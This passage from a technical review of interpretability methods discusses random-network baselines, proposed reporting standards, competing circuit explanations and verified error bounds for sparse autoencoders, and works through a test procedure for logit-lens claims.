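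They compared trained and random networks using three kinds of probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. Here they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training them helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

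Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several explanations often fit the same evidence, and they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation $e$ has the lowest average error

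$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question and $D$ is the measure of error. If several explanations tie, the researcher should report all of them.

For example, suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating B leaves every output unchanged, which suggests that A is the whole circuit. Ablating A suggests the same about B. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that only A matters.

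### What failing or passing shows

The analogy with the salmon is imperfect because a random network, unlike a dead fish, takes in its input and passes on much of it. A review that contains "terrible" may leave a trace of that word in the average activation, so a probe that finds sentiment in a random BERT can be correct. Failing the test counts against the claim that the model learned to represent sentiment, but not against the claim that we can read sentiment from its activations. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the token embeddings.

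A method can also be valid because it gives the same result on trained and untrained networks. For example, the output of a tool that displays the limits set by the causal mask should not depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues say an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights may still be informative about the architecture, but that people should use it only where knowing the architecture is enough.

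Passing isn't sufficient either, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. A saliency map made by scrambling the network's weights would change completely when the weights changed, but it would explain nothing. Tests based on a model's behaviour can be especially easy to pass, because a random network usually doesn't have that behaviour. In the example with A and B, a random network probably wouldn't copy its input at all, so each of the two wrong explanations would fit the trained network better.

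### Choosing the comparison

Different comparisons answer different questions.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and input | The result depends on the weights |
| The layers after the embeddings | Architecture, input and trained embeddings | The later layers learned something |
| The task or text used in training | Architecture and training method | The result depends on what this model was trained on |
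| The training labels, which are shuffled | Architecture and training inputs | The result depends on the real link between inputs and labels |
| The autoencoder's directions | The trained model | The directions the autoencoder learned matter |

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of brain activity. It uses random models to measure how well the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout predict the recordings without training. Its main comparison is between models trained on stories and models trained on code, which tests whether the content of the training text matters.

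*PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks that solve differential equations. Shuffling a concept's values across space was useless as a baseline because it destroyed their smoothness, so every concept in the data passed easily. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, since these also compute smooth functions.

Some random baselines are almost impossible to beat. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) measured how much of a direction lay in a set of directions related to morality, and compared this with random directions matched to the statistics of the model's activations. In a Qwen model, 5% of the random directions scored above 0.92 out of 1, which left almost no room for a real direction to stand out. In OLMo-3, the same threshold was 0.26.

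Whether a test separates trained networks from untrained ones also depends on the measure. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) tested whether models that make predictions from tables process the known labels jointly. Its main measure was at least 29.5% for every query to a trained model and never above 3.4% for copies with random weights. For four of the five models, a simpler measure did not distinguish the trained model from the random copies.

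One random network may not be enough, because random networks also differ from each other. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes a network's representations as geometric structures, and the sizes of these structures varied greatly between random starting points. For one design, five of twelve structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) allows for this variation by comparing a trained Earth system model's integrated-gradients maps with those from five random models, and the random models' maps with each other. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other. The maps also looked almost nothing like the input, whereas those from Inception v3 showed the bird's outline, so a method's result on one kind of model isn't enough to predict how it will behave on another.

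An explanation based partly on architecture can still distinguish a trained network from an untrained one if it also depends on training. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) explains an image generator's output partly by its design, which makes it work on small patches. The paper also predicts that the generator will favour patches close to those in its training data. On handwritten digits, the gap between predicted and actual probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 0.016 for the trained network and averaged 0.438 for three untrained networks with the same design.

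## What a paper should state and test

Several papers from 2026 propose standards for interpretability research. Lin and Liu, Joshi and colleagues, and Moshkovitz and colleagues each audit the field and then provide a checklist. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also propose standards in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, as do Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*.

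None of the five is specific to architectural arguments, so it helps to apply them to one. Suppose a paper claims that the logit lens shows what a model has computed by layer 20, because every sublayer adds its output to the same residual stream.

| Proposal | What it requires | What it would catch in this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | List the assumptions behind a causal claim and stress at least one | The unstated assumption that layer 20 uses the same directions as the last layer |
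| Joshi and colleagues | Match the strength of each claim to the kind of evidence | "Has worked out" is about the model's computation, but a lens reading is only an observation |
| Lee and colleagues | Make claims falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | The paper names no result that would count against the claim |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Define the goal, make falsifiable claims, test faithfulness, name an application and evaluate with users | "Worked out" has no definition, and the paper cites the architecture instead of a test |
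| Lan and colleagues | Keep reviewing findings after publication | Later evidence that the lens fails on other models with the same design |

### Stating the assumptions and limiting the claim

Lin and Liu borrow their standard from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another normally state what must be true for their data to show it. They want interpretability researchers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the cause. In the main text, researchers should number their assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. They should also test each core assumption, show how their conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.

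The protocol's worked example is a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small, which used activation patching to find a circuit for choosing the right name in sentences about two people. Under the protocol, the study would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't switch on a parallel route, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. Reviewers could then have asked about parallel routes before the paper came out, rather than a year later.

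The protocol has a loophole for architectural arguments. It applies only to papers that use causal language, and Lin and Liu say that papers can avoid it by describing their claims differently. An author could write that the lens "reads out" layer 20 and list no assumptions, but many readers would still conclude that the model uses what the lens shows.

Joshi and colleagues cover more of these cases because they classify a claim by what its wording implies. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from those activations. If changing the activations makes refusal more common, the researcher can say that intervening on them changes refusal under the conditions tested. The highest level covers claims about what would have happened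 on one particular prompt and claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. Their checklist also includes which alternative explanations remain, what the researchers varied, and which models and tasks the claim covers.

Sorting claims in this way is hard. Seven language models classified the same 186 claims with the same instructions, and all seven agreed on a claim's level only 34% of the time. Individual models judged between 34% and 66% of the claims to be worded too strongly. The checklist and the instructions also classify the very common verb "encodes" differently. The checklist counts "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but the instructions put "encodes" at the highest level, so a paper could follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming. It is safer to report the measurement itself, for example that the lens ranked the right country among its top ten tokens on 80% of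 questions.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

Lee and colleagues call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could show it to be wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and inputs, and predictive if it can be used to predict how the model will behave in new conditions. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into the masculine form in Spanish, and a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for doctors or for men. Both explanations fit the data, but they make different predictions about a sentence in which a man has another job.

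They also rate four families of methods against the three standards and find that none meets all three and that attention fails each one. But falsifiability depends on the specific claim as well as the method. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention weights to predict the effects of deleting parts of a prompt, and those predictions could easily have been wrong. A paper should therefore apply the standards to its own claims rather than rely on a general rating of its method.

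The checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues comes closest to naming architectural arguments. It lists "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a common failure of falsifiability. They also point out that tests of faithfulness can disagree, because randomising a model's weights, perturbing its input and retraining it without the highlighted features measure different things. A paper therefore needs to explain why its test fits its claim. The last two items on the checklist, a real-world application and an evaluation with users, matter for tools meant to help people make decisions. A logit lens could be accurate without either, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say they aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to people, not at basic research on model internals.

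Lan and colleagues focus on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. To resolve such conflicts sooner, Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticism, with a system for tracking what each claim depends on. This tracking could be especially useful for architectural arguments, because so many papers repeat the same ones. When a new design drops ordinary residual addition, as Kimi K3's does, researchers could look up which findings depend on it.

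### When several explanations pass the test

An explanation can pass all of a paper's tests and still be only one of many that would pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the team to check every possible circuit.

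The team found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations as logic gates, all consistent with its activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps, checking that changing a step had the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

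The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

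These counts treat the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate explanation, so they overstate how many different accounts of what the network does there are. The networks are also far simpler than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. How much the problem matters depends on the claim being made. If the aim is to predict or control the network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. A claim to have found "the" algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

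Tasks with several known solutions are useful for checking this. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which uses axioms to judge explanations, studies a two-layer transformer trained on the logic problem 2-SAT. The model must decide whether any assignment of true and false to up to five variables satisfies ten conditions, each involving two variables. It could try every assignment, since five variables allow only 32, or it could follow chains of implications as standard algorithms do. Both approaches give the right answers, so accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

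Researchers can also build data where they know what a method should find. Korznikov and colleagues did this and showed that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its data fairly well and still miss the true features.

The researcher's own choices are another source of competing conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes listing every combination of choices that a competent analyst could defend, running the analysis with each, and reporting

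$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that lead to conclusion $c$. If 9 out of 12 combinations agree, $\pi^*$ is 0.75. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which combination is correct. However, all of the combinations can agree and be wrong if they share a false assumption. Every version of a logit lens analysis assumes that the unembedding can read the middle layers, for example.

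### Proving a limit on the error

When a method replaces part of a model with an approximation, researchers can sometimes prove how large the error can get. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which imitate an MLP.

They start with a sentence, choose a target word, and rewrite the text before it using synonyms or a paraphrase. They record the activation at the target word for each version. The smallest and largest values of each entry define a box, which contains all the recorded activations and everything in between. For a sparse autoencoder, they want the smallest number $\delta$ such that

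$$\max_j \big|h_j - \mathrm{SAE}(h)_j\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of the activation. Searching the box for bad cases gives a lower limit on $\delta$. To get an upper limit, a verification program passes the whole box through the autoencoder at once. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one plus a margin wide enough to cover the difference. The true value must lie between the two limits.

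Ladner and Althoff obtained upper and lower limits on the error for every layer of GPT-2. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the typical upper limit was below 1. Both limits rose in later layers, so the increase isn't just due to the verifier's margins getting wider. They conclude that the later layers' substitutes are arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Errors were generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation and not just their own input.

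There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, $\delta$ is an absolute error, and Kim and colleagues found that the residual stream grows with depth in Pre-LN models, which include GPT-2, so the same percentage error would give a larger $\delta$ in later layers. Dividing $\delta$ by the size of the activations would show how much of the trend remains. Second, the box includes combinations of values that perhaps no sentence would produce, and both limits can depend on them.

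Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to keep its error small across the whole box. This lowered the upper limit by about 90% and reduced the number of features active on a typical input from 74 to about 14. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. The autoencoder may not be the cause, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time.

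Stable features don't show that a substitute is accurate. When the search for bad cases used boxes based on single synonyms, about 18 of the top 20 features stayed in place for GPT-2's transcoders, compared with 11 for its autoencoders, even though the transcoders generally had larger errors.

The proofs cover one layer at a time, so they don't bound how much error builds up across the model. They also measure errors in the activations, not in the model's output. Still, they hold for every point in a region, whereas the error terms in an attribution graph make it exact only on one prompt.

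### A procedure for architectural arguments

The following procedure is a synthesis. It adapts these proposals to architectural arguments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write out the exact identity, including which model designs it holds for and what it holds fixed.
2. Name the step from the identity to the claim.
3. Before collecting results, say what observation would show that this step is false.
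4. Run that test on the model the claim is about.
5. Repeat the test on an untrained control.
6. Compare the method with a simple baseline.

The first step needs only algebra. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims that a calculation can disprove from claims that need an experiment or a user study.

Suppose researchers apply the logit lens to a new 40-layer model. They give the model the prompt "The main language of the country whose capital is Lima is", and it answers "Spanish". At layer 20, the lens shows "Peru", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers want to claim that the model works out "Peru" and uses it to reach "Spanish".

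The identity is that $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{20})$ gives the logits the model would produce if every sublayer after layer 20 added nothing. The researchers first need to check that the model uses ordinary residual addition. They should also apply the lens to the last layer, where its output should match the model's own logits except for rounding. A mismatch would mean the code has a mistake, such as a missing normalisation, but a match would not support the claim about Peru.

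Beyond the identity, the claim assumes that the direction the unembedding maps to "Peru" also represents Peru at layer 20, and that the later layers use that direction to produce "Spanish". These assumptions need separate tests, because the model could represent Peru in this way and still produce the answer without using that direction.

To test the first assumption, the researchers could write 100 similar questions about different countries and keep the ones the model answers correctly. "Peru" should rank higher on the question about Lima than on questions about other capitals. If it ranks equally high on all of them, the lens just favours that word, which is the kind of bias Belrose and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. They should choose the layer using half of the questions and measure the result on the other half, since the best of 40 layers will look good partly by luck. If the test fails,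 the lens can't recover the country at that layer, but the model may still store it along another direction.

To test the second assumption, researchers could swap the strengths of the "Peru" and "Brazil" directions at layer 20, as Gurnee and colleagues did with other concepts. This should change the answer to "Portuguese" much more often than an equally large change along random directions does. To rule out a direct effect on the answer, they could compare this swap with a swap of "Spanish" and "Portuguese", which should start to change the answer only at later layers.

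A good control keeps the trained embedding and unembedding and randomises only the layers between them. Randomising the whole model would be too easy a control, because a random unembedding would be unlikely to show "Peru" at all. The embedding of "Lima" may already resemble the output direction for "Peru", and it remains one of the terms summed in the residual stream at that word's position. If "Peru" ranks almost as high at that position in the control as in the trained model, the reading may reflect an association between the two words rather than something the layers retrieved.

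As a baseline for the swap, the researchers could average the activations over several questions about Peru, do the same for Brazil, and use the difference between the averages as a direction. If this baseline changes the answer far more often than the swap does, the lens captures only part of what the model uses. If the two work about equally well, the lens still has the advantage of needing no example questions.

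If the readings pass but the swaps fail, the paper can still report that the lens identifies the country on these questions, which may be enough for monitoring the model. If both pass, the paper can add that the "Peru" direction at layer 20 influences the answer. It would need further evidence to claim that this direction is the only route to the answer, or that the result holds for other layers and models.

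### Objections

One objection is that these checks take too much work. For the logit lens, the extra work is modest, mainly running the model on a few hundred short prompts. Other methods take more work to check. For example, an untrained control for a sparse autoencoder requires training a second autoencoder. Formal verification took Ladner and Althoff a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. At that rate, 200 sentences and GPT-2's 12 layers would take about 56 hours, and the largest model they studied had only 2.6 billion parameters.

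Strict standards could also discourage early work, when nobody knows yet which ideas are worth testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that deep learning advanced through methods that worked long before anyone could explain them. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became more accurate, whereas explainability research has no such signal. This reply is good for methods judged by whether their output looks sensible, but weaker for steering or for predicting the effects of deletion, where researchers can measure success directly.

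Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one with weak support. An exploratory paper could complete the first three steps of the procedure and leave the experiments to others. Reporting these steps would take only a paragraph, and other researchers would then know what to test.

Checklists can also become a formality. Lin and Liu acknowledge that papers might copy standard lists of assumptions, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A statement of which specific result would refute the claim is harder to fake, particularly if the researchers publish it before running the experiment.

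Test cases with known answers may not resemble real models. A network that computes XOR has little in common with a language model, and artificial features may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Failing such a test is a reason to doubt a method, but passing is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere. Questions like the one about Lima are a compromise. Researchers can use them on the real model and know which country should appear, but they don't know whether the model needs the country, since it may have learned to go straight from "Lima" to "Spanish". If it has, "Peru" could appear in every reading, and swapping it for another country would not change the model's answer.
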